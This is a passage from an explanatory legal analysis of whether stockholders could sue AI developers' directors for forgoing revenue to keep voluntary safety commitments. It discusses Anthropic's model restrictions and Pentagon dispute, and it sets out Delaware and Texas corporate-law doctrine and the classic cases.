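# Fiduciary Duty Lawsuits and Voluntary AI Safety Commitments

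## Safety commitments that cost money and the duties of directors

The companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, have made public safety commitments, which are voluntary promises to test, delay, restrict or withhold an AI system because of its risks. For example, a developer may promise to test each new model for the ability to help with a cyberattack and to withhold any model that performs too well on the test. One of the best-known commitments is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company requires stronger safeguards for more capable models.

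Legislatures have begun to regulate some of what voluntary commitments cover, most notably the European Union with its AI Act, but much still depends on the commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and concludes that voluntary commitments govern the most capable systems in practice, though they are the weakest of the six designs.

Directors of the companies that make these promises owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and its stockholders. A director who gives up revenue to keep a safety promise might therefore expect a lawsuit. Whether such a suit could win, and whether the prospect of one changes what boards do, are questions of corporate law, mostly Delaware's.

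Keeping a safety commitment costs money. By the time a model fails a safety test, the developer has already paid to train it, and customers may go to a rival each week the model is off the market. Limits on use also turn away certain buyers, sometimes very large ones.

### Three decisions and their price

Anthropic supplies the best-documented cases. In April 2026 it announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's technical report on the model, attributes the decision to a large jump in capabilities over the company's previous best model. Anthropic was worried about cybersecurity because Mythos was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations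 got access for defensive work. They paid $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens, after up to $100 million in free credits.

The restriction lasted two months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that on June 9 the company released Fable 5, the same underlying model with safeguards that send risky requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, accepted that some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model. Anthropic does not seem to have given a figure for the sales it lost in those two months. It launched Fable 5 at twice the price of its Opus models, which suggests that it expected plenty of demand.

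Some observers doubt the stated motive. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson sympathizes with cynics who see such announcements as scare-mongering for marketing, and he points to how soon the public version followed. The software developer Simon Willison found the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off. The cynical reading is easier for directors to defend to an angry stockholder, because a restriction that also serves as advertising is an investment in the brand.

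The second decision, Anthropic's refusal to lift usage limits for the Pentagon, is much better documented because it went to court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the department told the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

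On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said the department would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defense work. Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused two days later. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March.

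In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the refusal. He argued that today's models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, which is a safety reason in the narrow sense, and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, which is a moral reason. He had made much the same case to the department in private emails over the preceding weeks, citing what the company knew from training and testing the model. These emails make the stated motive more credible here than in the Mythos case, since it does not rest on a public statement alone.

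The costs are harder to pin down. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* collects what the company's executives told the courts in March:

| Executive | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Krishna Rao, chief financial officer | Hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk from Defense Department work alone; "multiple billions" across the whole business |
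| Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of public sector | Immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts |
| Paul Smith, chief commercial officer | More than $100 million of expected sales gone after one partner switched to a rival; talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million disrupted |

These are mostly a plaintiff's forecasts, written to persuade judges that the harm was urgent. Anthropic went on to take in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). It may still have earned billions less than it otherwise would have.

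Most of the projected loss came from the government's reaction and from nervous customers, with comparatively little from the contract. A stockholder could still argue that the company's leaders knowingly accepted the larger loss, because Hegseth had made the threat before Amodei refused.

The courts have so far split on whether the government acted lawfully. In August the district court found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation made under a separate statute (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree. Anthropic has warned investors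 that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

The third decision, which gets less attention, was to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In the same February statement, Amodei said Anthropic had chosen to forgo "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by doing so. This is the company's own figure, and it comes without a breakdown. The motive was national security more than any fault in the model, so the decision is a safety commitment only in a broad sense.

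### What directors owe

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute, the board of directors manages a corporation's business or oversees the people who do, which includes deciding when a product is ready to sell. Stockholders own the corporation but do not run it. They elect the directors, vote on a few large matters and can sell their shares if they dislike the results.

That power comes with two duties. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide and to give the matter proper attention. A board that postponed a model because of a rumored test failure, without looking at the results, would be vulnerable to a claim under this duty. The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the interests of the corporation and its stockholders ahead of their own. A director who voted for the delay while holding a large stake in a competitor would have a conflict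 of interest, even if there were good safety reasons for the delay.

Directors must also act in good faith. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that this is part of the duty of loyalty, so a director who consciously ignores a known duty is disloyal even without profiting from it. Senior officers, such as a chief executive, owe the same duties.

The business judgment rule is the presumption that a board's decision is valid if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the outcome and acted in good faith. When the rule applies, a court will not second-guess the decision, even if it turned out badly.

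In a derivative suit, a stockholder sues on the corporation's behalf over harm done to it, and any money recovered goes to the corporation. In a direct suit, a stockholder sues over harm to their own interests, such as the loss of a vote, and keeps any money recovered.

Delaware matters so much because American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes among a company, its directors and its stockholders. Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco but is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law would govern a stockholder's claim that its directors had breached their duties.

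| Developer | Legal form | State of incorporation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Delaware |
| OpenAI (OpenAI Group PBC) | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | Delaware |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | Ordinary corporation | Delaware |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Delaware |
| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | Washington |
| SpaceX (owner of the former xAI) | Ordinary corporation | Texas |

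A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives its stated benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains in the long run.

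A company can also give up PBC status. Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC. In August 2025 CNBC reported, citing Nevada state records, that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024. Farrell Fritz's *From Algorithms to Altruism*, a client note prompted by a later $5 billion funding round, still described xAI as a benefit corporation and warned investors about what that meant. SpaceX has since bought xAI, according to Freedman's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

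### The release-delay example

Two of the three real decisions are about who may use a model and for what, and none has a firm dollar cost, so a simpler hypothetical case makes the law easier to follow. A developer's finished model fails a safety test that the company had publicly promised to apply before any release. The board postpones the launch by 90 days to fix the fault, and the company forgoes $3 billion in revenue.

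A figure of $3 billion seems quite realistic for a leading developer with a much better model that it has not released. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion, it equals about 16 days of sales, or 18% of the quarter.

The two sides in a lawsuit would dispute how much of the lost revenue would have been profit. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for that quarter as 11%. At that rate, $3 billion of sales yields about $330 million. The true loss would probably be higher, because the developer has already paid for training and each extra sale of a finished model should earn more than the average. It could also be lower, since some customers will buy 90 days later. A failed release also has costs, and a board that believed the test result would count the damage it avoided.

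### Fear of a suit, or the excuse of one

Delaware courts give directors of traditional corporations more room than lawyers sometimes suggest. The law firm Farrell Fritz, for instance, tells clients that these directors must "focus exclusively on maximizing stockholder value." A director who hears this from counsel, with $3 billion at stake, could reasonably decide that the safest legal course is to ship the model. This can happen without anyone filing a lawsuit, because even a weak one would take up months of executives' time and put board emails in front of opposing lawyers.

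Pressure from investors also weighs against costly safety commitments. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Directors who read such commentary will know which decisions might lower the share price, though neither article is a legal threat.

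A board may also want to release a model because a competitor is about to, and then claim that its fiduciary duty left it no choice, since a legal obligation sounds better than losing customers. Outsiders would need minutes, emails and testimony to distinguish this board from one that actually feared a lawsuit.

On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's S-1, the company plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety and will not slow frontier development on its own, because doing so would do no good unless the rest of the industry joined in. That is an argument about competition, not fiduciary duty. However, a prospectus is a sales document carefully vetted by lawyers, so it is weak evidence of what a board would do if a model failed a safety test.

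As of early December 2026, no stockholder appears to have sued the directors of an AI company for giving up revenue on safety grounds. Someone may have tried, since a private demand letter or a quiet settlement would leave no public record.

Most of the suits filed so far allege too little caution. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a derivative suit in California in which the plaintiff accuses Alphabet's directors of ignoring warnings that the company was misleading the public and training its models unlawfully. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety," as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive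 Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against five developers. AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) describes the relief they seek as a freeze on the developers' models.

The Pentagon refusal looks like the best test so far, because the decision was public, the projected loss was in the billions, and there have been nine months for someone to object. But it may offer a cautious board only limited comfort, because Anthropic was a private company when it refused. Its investors had bought into a business that advertised its safety mission, and many of them presumably wanted to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic has now applied to list on Nasdaq. Once it is listed, anyone with a brokerage account will be able to buy shares and object to later decisions.

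## Who can sue and what they need to get into court

A stockholder who sues over a safety commitment has to show that the suit can proceed before a judge will consider whether the directors did something wrong. Most suits over a decision like the one in the release-delay example would probably fail at this stage.

### Owning stock at the right time

Section 327 of Delaware's corporation statute requires a derivative plaintiff to have owned stock when the board made the decision being challenged, or to have received it later by operation of law, such as by inheritance. The rule stops people from buying shares to sue over past decisions. Someone who buys Anthropic stock on Nasdaq therefore cannot bring a derivative suit over the company's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, but could bring one over a decision the board makes after the purchase. Delaware courts also expect the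 plaintiff to keep the stock until the case ends.

A shareholder in an ordinary corporation needs only one share to start a derivative suit. Section 327 sets no minimum holding, according to Open Casebook, a collection of free legal teaching materials. A person with one share of Alphabet could start such a suit over a delayed Google model.

### Asking for records

The plaintiff will later have to plead specific facts, but outsiders rarely know what a board discussed. Stockholders therefore often begin by using section 220, which gives them a qualified right to inspect company records. Delaware courts had steadily widened this right from formal documents, such as minutes, to emails and texts, according to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025).

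The Delaware General Assembly reversed much of that in March 2025. Its *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) limits "books and records" to nine kinds of document. The useful ones here are the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials that directors received in connection with their decisions. The new rules apply retroactively, except to demands made, and cases pending, on or before February 17, 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025). Further amendments took effect in August 2026 but changed only three other sections of the statute, which Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists.

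The stockholder sends the company a written demand under oath, in good faith and for a proper purpose. The demand must describe the purpose and the records sought with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to the purpose. If the company refuses or does not answer within five business days, the stockholder can sue for the records in the Court of Chancery, the Delaware court that hears most corporate disputes.

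Getting records beyond the nine categories is much harder. Under the new rules, the stockholder must show a "compelling need" for the extra records and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that they are necessary and essential (Wright, 2025). In *Moran v. Unation, Inc.*, an early decision under those rules, Robert Moran, the former chief executive of an events company, met that standard and won nearly everything he had asked for. But the magistrate had to accept his factual allegations as true because the company never properly appeared in court, whereas a large AI developer would contest all of them.

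A stockholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing also needs a credible basis for suspecting it. The standard is low, but disagreeing with a decision is not enough. In the release-delay example, the public facts are that a model failed a test and the board then did what the company had promised, which looks like directors doing their job. A report that a director owned a large stake in a rival developer, or that the board never saw the test results, would give the stockholder much stronger grounds for suspicion.

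Such a report might come from the press, and a recent ruling makes press reports more useful. In *Paramount Global v. Rhode Island*, news stories had suggested that the controlling stockholder, who had enough votes to direct the company, blocked its sale so that she could sell her own interest first and for more. A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026) reports that the court allowed reliable hearsay and, in exceptional circumstances, evidence that emerged after the demand for records. The justices split 3-2, which *Hindsight Is 20/20* (Rosenello and Brown, 2026) describes as very unusual for a records case. The dispute dates from 2024, so the old version of section 220 presumably governed it, but the ruling probably carries over to the new version because Wright applied the credible-basis requirement there too.

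The 2025 changes make a board's emails less likely to appear in a complaint. Most emails now stay private unless a suit survives a motion to dismiss and the parties begin exchanging evidence. But if the company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent," so directors who agreed to a 90-day delay in a group chat might have to hand over the chat.

The company can also require the stockholder to keep the records confidential, which matters if the board papers describe how a model helped with a cyberattack. It may redact passages unrelated to the stockholder's purpose, and it may insist that any later complaint incorporate all the records it produced. If the plaintiff then quotes one sentence expressing worry from a board paper, the judge can read the rest of the paper too.

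### Whose loss it is

In the release-delay example, the company lost the revenue. Stockholders may also have lost money, because the share price fell, but their loss reflects the company's. The claim is therefore derivative under the test Delaware's Supreme Court set in *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (2004).

A direct claim would need a different injury, such as a misleading statement the company made to stockholders before a vote. Plaintiffs like direct claims because they can sue without first approaching the board.

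### Asking the board, or explaining why not

A derivative claim belongs to the corporation, and the board normally decides whether the corporation sues anyone, including its own directors. The plaintiff can formally demand that the board sue. Plaintiffs rarely want to do this, because Delaware courts treat the demand as a concession that the board is fit to consider it. If the directors then refuse, the business judgment rule also protects their refusal.

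Most plaintiffs instead try to show that a demand would be futile. The test comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). Facebook's board had approved a change to its stock that would have let Mark Zuckerberg give away most of his shares while keeping voting control. Stockholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial. A pension fund then brought a derivative suit to recover what the episode had cost the company, without first asking the board to act.

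The court asks three questions about each director in office when the plaintiff sues. A "yes" to any of them disqualifies that director, and demand is futile if at least half the board is disqualified. On a board of seven, at least four directors must be disqualified.

| Question about each director | Likely answer in the release-delay example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the director get a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct? | No. Directors who own stock lose money along with everyone else. | A large stake in a competitor that gained from the delay |
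| Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability? | No, if the directors read the test results and acted in good faith. | Evidence of bad faith or disloyalty |
| Does the director lack independence from someone who benefited or faces such liability? | No, because nobody seems to fit that description. | A conflicted chief executive on whom the director depends |

Exculpation clauses make the question about liability difficult for plaintiffs. These charter provisions free directors from paying damages for breach of the duty of care, and Facebook had one, as most large Delaware companies do. The court held that a claim covered by the clause does not make a demand futile, because a director who would owe no damages can consider the claim impartially. Even gross carelessness about a safety test would therefore not be enough. The plaintiff would need specific facts suggesting that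 at least half the directors acted disloyally or in bad faith.

The pension fund lost on the question about independence. Facebook had nine directors and did not dispute that three of them, including Zuckerberg, were unable to consider a demand impartially, so the fund needed to show the same for two more. It argued that Reed Hastings, the founder of Netflix, was biased toward letting founders keep control and gave to some of the same causes as Zuckerberg. The court said that Hastings might sincerely believe founder control was good for the company, and that giving to the same causes did not make him beholden to anyone.

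The reasoning in *United Food* helps AI boards, whose directors may have been chosen partly because they worry about AI risk. A shared belief in caution should not disqualify a director unless a personal tie or financial interest lies behind it, even if a plaintiff calls the directors ideologues who put a cause ahead of the company. The Delaware Supreme Court also noted that an independent board could reasonably decline to pursue even a claim that was likely to succeed, given the time and money involved.

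### The ownership threshold in a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI are PBCs, so a stockholder who thinks either board gave safety too much weight would probably have to claim that the board wrongly balanced profit against other interests. Section 367 limits who can bring that claim.

The current text, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, covers "any action to enforce the balancing requirement," direct or derivative. Older summaries can be misleading about which suits are covered, because the version in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) mentioned only derivative suits. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, they need only 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less.

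If Anthropic were worth $965 billion, 2% of its shares would cost about $19.3 billion, so before it listed, only a very large investor or a coalition of investors could sue. Once it listed, the requirement would fall to $2 million in shares, or about 0.0002% of the company. Because $2 million is less than 2% of any listed PBC worth more than $100 million, the $2 million threshold would in practice apply to every sizable AI developer that went public as a PBC.

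Many pension funds and hedge funds, and some individuals, could easily meet the lower threshold of $2 million in stock. Campaigners who think the company is taking too many risks could also qualify, since section 367 doesn't distinguish between plaintiffs who want more profit and those who want more safety. Smaller holders can pool their shares. Plaintiffs in a derivative suit must still satisfy section 327, so buying $2 million of stock after a controversial decision would not by itself be enough.

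A low threshold for suing does not make the case easier to win. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit by stockholders of a student-loan PBC who objected to a rescue financing. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs had conceded that the directors who approved the financing were disinterested, and that the statute protects an informed, disinterested balancing decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

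The threshold does not replace the demand requirement either. Under section 365(c), if a director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance properly does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for purposes of exculpation, unless the charter provides otherwise. Under this rule and *United Food*, a plaintiff who alleges only bad balancing by unconflicted directors will usually have to let the board decide whether to sue.

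Because of section 367, a small investor has easier access to court in an ordinary corporation than in a PBC. A holder with $10,000 of stock might try to avoid the section by alleging a conflict of interest without challenging how the directors balanced competing interests. That should work if the conflict is real. Directors would reply that a complaint about too much safety is really a balancing claim, and it is unclear how the Court of Chancery would treat a case that involved both.

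### Customers, employees and the public

The people a PBC is supposed to benefit cannot enforce the balancing requirement. Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to someone just because that person has an interest in the public benefit or an interest that the company's conduct materially affects. Under Section 367, only stockholders who own enough shares can sue to enforce the requirement. A customer harmed by a model released too early may have a claim under consumer or injury law, but not under the PBC statute.

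The same goes for an employee who thinks the company ignored a failed safety test, unless the employee owns stock. Many employees of AI companies do, and after a listing, a group of them could fairly easily reach $2 million in combined shares. Unexercised options would not count, because they are only a right to buy shares.

Delaware keeps employees from suing to enforce directors' duties, and other jurisdictions also restrict them. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares several common-law countries, finds that employees have an "exceptionally limited ability" to enforce these duties. It covers companies that adopt AI rather than develop it, but employees of AI developers face the same obstacle. Founders and donors who sue an AI company's nonprofit parent rely on different law, including the law of charities.

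### Texas sets a higher bar

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 29, lets listed Texas corporations keep small stockholders from bringing derivative suits by requiring a minimum stake of up to 3%. Sautter and Baheti (2026), in *Delaware and Texas Are Moving Toward India on Shareholder Rights*, add that private companies with 500 or more shareholders can do the same. Tesla adopted the 3% maximum, a stake Sautter and Baheti value at roughly $42 billion.

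Unlike section 367, the Texas rule doesn't let shareholders of listed companies qualify by the dollar value of their shares instead of a percentage, and it applies to every kind of derivative claim, including claims that directors were disloyal. At the $965 billion valuation used above, a 3% stake would be worth about $29 billion.

A board can adopt the threshold even after a dispute has begun. Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned 100 shares of Southwest Airlines, was waiting for its board to answer his demand letter when the law took effect on May 14, 2025. Southwest changed its bylaws two days later and then relied on the change to refuse the demand, the National Law Review reports. Gusinsky sued anyway. A federal court dismissed the case in March 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026). Gusinsky would have needed more than 14 million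 of Southwest's roughly 491 million outstanding shares to meet the threshold.

SpaceX, which bought xAI, is the only leading AI developer incorporated in Texas. Fortune (2026) reported that it moved there from Delaware in 2024 and that its bylaws bar derivative suits by anyone with less than 3% of its shares. A qualifying stake would cost tens of billions of dollars, according to the National Law Review. SpaceX stockholders also face a broad ban on class actions, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New Shareholder Arbitration Policy* (2026), so they cannot easily use one to get around the threshold.

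Tesla, which develops self-driving software and robots, is also covered. The Texas law would reach the other leading developers only if they reincorporated in Texas. The rule would protect SpaceX's directors from a small stockholder's derivative suit whether they ignored warnings and released a dangerous model or delayed a safe one.

### What a court could order

A plaintiff who meets all of these requirements and wins benefits only through the value of their shares, because any damages go to the corporation. In the release-delay example, the lost profit might be around $330 million. Even if the directors somehow repaid all of it, an investor with $2 million of stock in a $965 billion company would gain about $700.

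The plaintiff's lawyers have more to gain. Facebook paid more than $68 million in fees to the lawyers whose suit got it to abandon Zuckerberg's stock plan before the case reached a judgment. It also spent over $20 million on its own defense. Lawyers whose suit pressed a developer into an early release might have grounds to request fees too, but they would have to show that the release benefited the corporation.

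Rescission cancels a transaction and puts the parties back where they started, so it does not suit a delay, which involves no transaction. It could matter if a safety commitment were a contract, such as one giving an outside group a veto over releases in return for payment. Even then, a court would hesitate to undo the deal at the expense of a group that had signed it in good faith.

Exculpation clauses cover only money damages, so they do not block an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) explains that, under Delaware's 2025 amendments, approval by disinterested directors or stockholders can protect insiders from both injunctions and damages in certain transactions where the insiders have a conflict of interest. An ordinary decision to postpone a model involves no such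 transaction, so a stockholder could still ask for an injunction.

The injunction would be difficult to get because it would have to order the company to release a product. Courts in corporate cases usually order a company not to complete a merger or hold a vote until it has fixed some problem. In *C&J Energy Services v. City of Miami* (2014), Delaware's Supreme Court held that an injunction requiring a party to act needs either a trial or undisputed facts. The plaintiff would therefore need a trial, because whether the model is safe enough to sell would be the most disputed fact in the case.

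A judge would also have to take over a decision that section 141(a) gives the board, and would have no obvious way to decide which safeguards the model needed or who should get access to it. If someone then used the released model to attack a hospital, the directors could say that they had followed a court order. The more natural remedy would be to send the decision back to directors without a conflict of interest, who might well choose the same delay. A trial would probably take longer than 90 days, and by then the model would be on sale.

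## What directors of an ordinary corporation may give up for safety

A stockholder whose case reached the merits would argue that an ordinary corporation exists to make money for its stockholders, so directors who turn down $3 billion to protect strangers are spending other people's money on their own cause. Two famous opinions, one from Michigan in 1919 and one from Delaware in 2010, seem to support this argument, but lawyers often cite both for more than the judges decided.

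### Henry Ford's dividend

In 1916 the Ford Motor Company was making huge profits, and Henry Ford, who controlled it, stopped paying the special dividends that stockholders had come to expect. He wanted to cut car prices and build an enormous factory on the River Rouge. John and Horace Dodge, who owned about 10% of the stock and had recently started making cars themselves, asked a court to order a dividend and stop the expansion.

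Ford's testimony did little to help his case. Kawaguchi (2014) reproduces part of the cross-examination, in which Ford confirmed having said, "I do not believe we should make such awful profits on our cars." In the same statement, Ford also made a reasonable business argument, that lower prices would bring in more buyers.

In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court upheld an order that Ford pay about $19 million in dividends. The court wrote that companies like Ford exist "primarily for the profit of the stockholders." It added that directors may choose how to pursue that goal but may not replace it with another.

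An AI company's stockholders would certainly quote that line. Rhee (2023) considers it unnecessary to the decision. Michigan courts could already order a dividend when a company had surplus profits it could safely pay out and the directors' refusal amounted to bad faith. The judges also declined to stop the factory, saying that they "are not business experts" and that companies must often plan for a distant future. Ford had to pay out surplus cash, but the court left decisions about running the business to the directors, and postponing a model is that kind of decision.

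Roe (2021) argues that Ford had commercial motives in *Dodge v. Ford* that he could not admit. He wanted to protect a very profitable monopoly, he needed cash for the factory, and he paid high wages partly to keep unions out. Saying so in court would have damaged the brand with workers and car buyers. If Roe is right, Ford lost partly because he gave the judges only his generous reasons. An AI developer could make the same mistake, since saying it delayed a model to protect humanity sounds better to customers and staff than saying it did so to avoid lawsuits.

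### Craigslist's poison pill

The Delaware case is harder for a cautious board to dismiss. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chandler (2010) describes craigslist, the classified-ads site, as a for-profit company that its managers ran largely as a community service. It had about 34 employees and charged only for job ads in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Founder Craig Newmark and chief executive Jim Buckmaster owned most of the shares and controlled the board. In 2004 eBay bought the remaining 28.4% under an agreement that allowed eBay to compete with craigslist.

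It did so in June 2007, when it launched a rival site in the United States. Six months later Newmark and Buckmaster responded with three measures:

- They adopted a poison pill, a plan that dilutes anyone who acquires more than a set share of the company. It stopped eBay from buying more stock and from selling its stake as a single block.
- They staggered the board's elections, so that eBay could no longer be sure of electing a director.
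- They offered new shares on terms that eBay declined, which cut its stake to 24.9%.

The two men defended the pill as a way to preserve craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to a company like eBay. After a nine-day trial, Chandler, who then headed the Court of Chancery, found that they had instead adopted the pill to punish eBay for competing, and that they had made no serious attempt to prove that the culture produced value for stockholders.

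He also found that they sincerely believed craigslist should not be about maximizing stockholder wealth, now or in the future. He admired the sentiment but ruled that directors of a for-profit corporation could not use it to defend a poison pill. They had taken millions of dollars from eBay and, at a minimum, had to promote the company's value for its stockholders.

Chandler reviewed the pill under enhanced scrutiny, a tougher test that Delaware courts took from the takeover case *Unocal*. It requires directors to show that they acted reasonably and for a proper corporate purpose. If a stockholder challenged a release delay, the stockholder would normally carry the burden instead. The opinion is therefore a weaker warning against costly safety commitments than it might seem if "safety" were substituted for Newmark and Buckmaster's "community service."

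eBay also did not ask the court to make craigslist charge for more of its listings. The free listings were by far the most expensive part of the two men's philosophy, and they continued after the judgment as before. Chandler wrote that, under the business judgment rule, the court would not question a rational judgment that charitable gifts, higher pay or a particular corporate culture ultimately benefits stockholders.

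Chandler's treatment of the staggered board shows how much the outcome depends on the test a court applies. The same two directors adopted the staggered board on the same day as the pill, and it also hurt eBay. But Chandler decided that it was not a takeover defense in a company the two men already controlled, so he applied the business judgment rule and let it stand.

### How the business judgment rule works in practice

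Delaware judges distinguish between what directors are supposed to do and what a court will check. Vice Chancellor Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, calls these the standard of conduct and the standard of review. Directors of an ordinary corporation are supposed to seek the greatest long-term value for its stockholders. Under the business judgment rule, a court checks only whether their decision had any rational business purpose, not whether it maximized that value.

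A stockholder can overcome the rule by showing that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, were not fully informed or acted in bad faith. The directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair, which is the strictest test Delaware courts apply to board decisions. The amount of money involved does not by itself trigger that test, so a delay that costs $3 billion gets the same deference as one that costs $3 million.

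*Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) is the classic example of that deference. The Chicago Cubs, a Delaware corporation, refused to install lights for night games. The other 19 major league teams played at night, and in 1966 more than half of all games were night games. The Cubs had lost money on baseball every year from 1961 to 1965. Shlensky, a minority stockholder, blamed the losses on poor attendance at day games and asked an Illinois court for damages and an order to install the lights.

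According to the complaint, Philip Wrigley, the club's president and owner of about 80% of its stock, thought that baseball was a "daytime sport" and that night games would harm the surrounding neighborhood. He had also allegedly made what looked like a damaging admission, that he was not interested in whether lights would make the Cubs more money.

The appeals court dismissed the case anyway, because Shlensky had not alleged fraud, illegality, a conflict of interest or anything close to them. The judges also offered business reasons of their own, suggesting that fans might stay away from a ballpark in a poor neighborhood and that the club had a long-term interest in the value of its property. They stressed that they were not deciding whether Wrigley was right.

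Two smaller points in the opinion would help an AI company. The judges held that directors need not follow the rest of their industry, even when their own company is losing money. A developer could cite this to defend withholding a model when its rivals have all released similar ones. The judges also faulted Shlensky for counting the extra ticket sales but not the full cost of playing at night. A stockholder who claims $3 billion in lost revenue would likewise have to account for the costs of an early release, including those of any incidents the failed test predicted.

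*Shlensky* and *eBay* are hard to reconcile on motive. Wrigley won even though he had allegedly disclaimed any interest in profit, much as Newmark and Buckmaster did. The type of decision and the burden of proof explain most of the difference. But an Illinois court decided *Shlensky*, and a Delaware judge today might be less willing to supply a business reason for a director who had rejected profit as a goal. Both Chandler and Laster put considerable weight on what the directors were trying to achieve.

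Directors who believe that a sacrifice will help the company have wide discretion to make it. Laster's example is *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), in which a company was about to sell one of its businesses for roughly $700 a share. Before the sale closed, the company bought back shares from retired employees at $162.46 each, which left $60 million more for the other stockholders. The Delaware Supreme Court let the buyback stand. Laster thinks the directors could also have let the retirees keep their shares, if they believed that current employees would see this and work harder. In his view, the business judgment rule would have protected either choice.

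The benefit can also be far off. Laster presumes that stockholders' money is permanent capital and that the company will last forever, so directors should aim for long-term value and need not work to a fixed schedule, even if this disappoints traders who want a quick profit. A fall in the share price on the day a developer announces a 90-day delay would therefore do very little to prove a breach of duty.

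### Disney's quarrel with Florida

Disney's public fight with Florida's government was a much larger matter than the Cubs' lights. In 2022 Disney first stayed silent on a Florida bill that limited classroom instruction on sexual orientation and gender identity, then opposed it after employees objected strongly. Florida's governor and legislature then allegedly retaliated by moving to dissolve the special district that gave Disney unusual control over the land around its Orlando parks.

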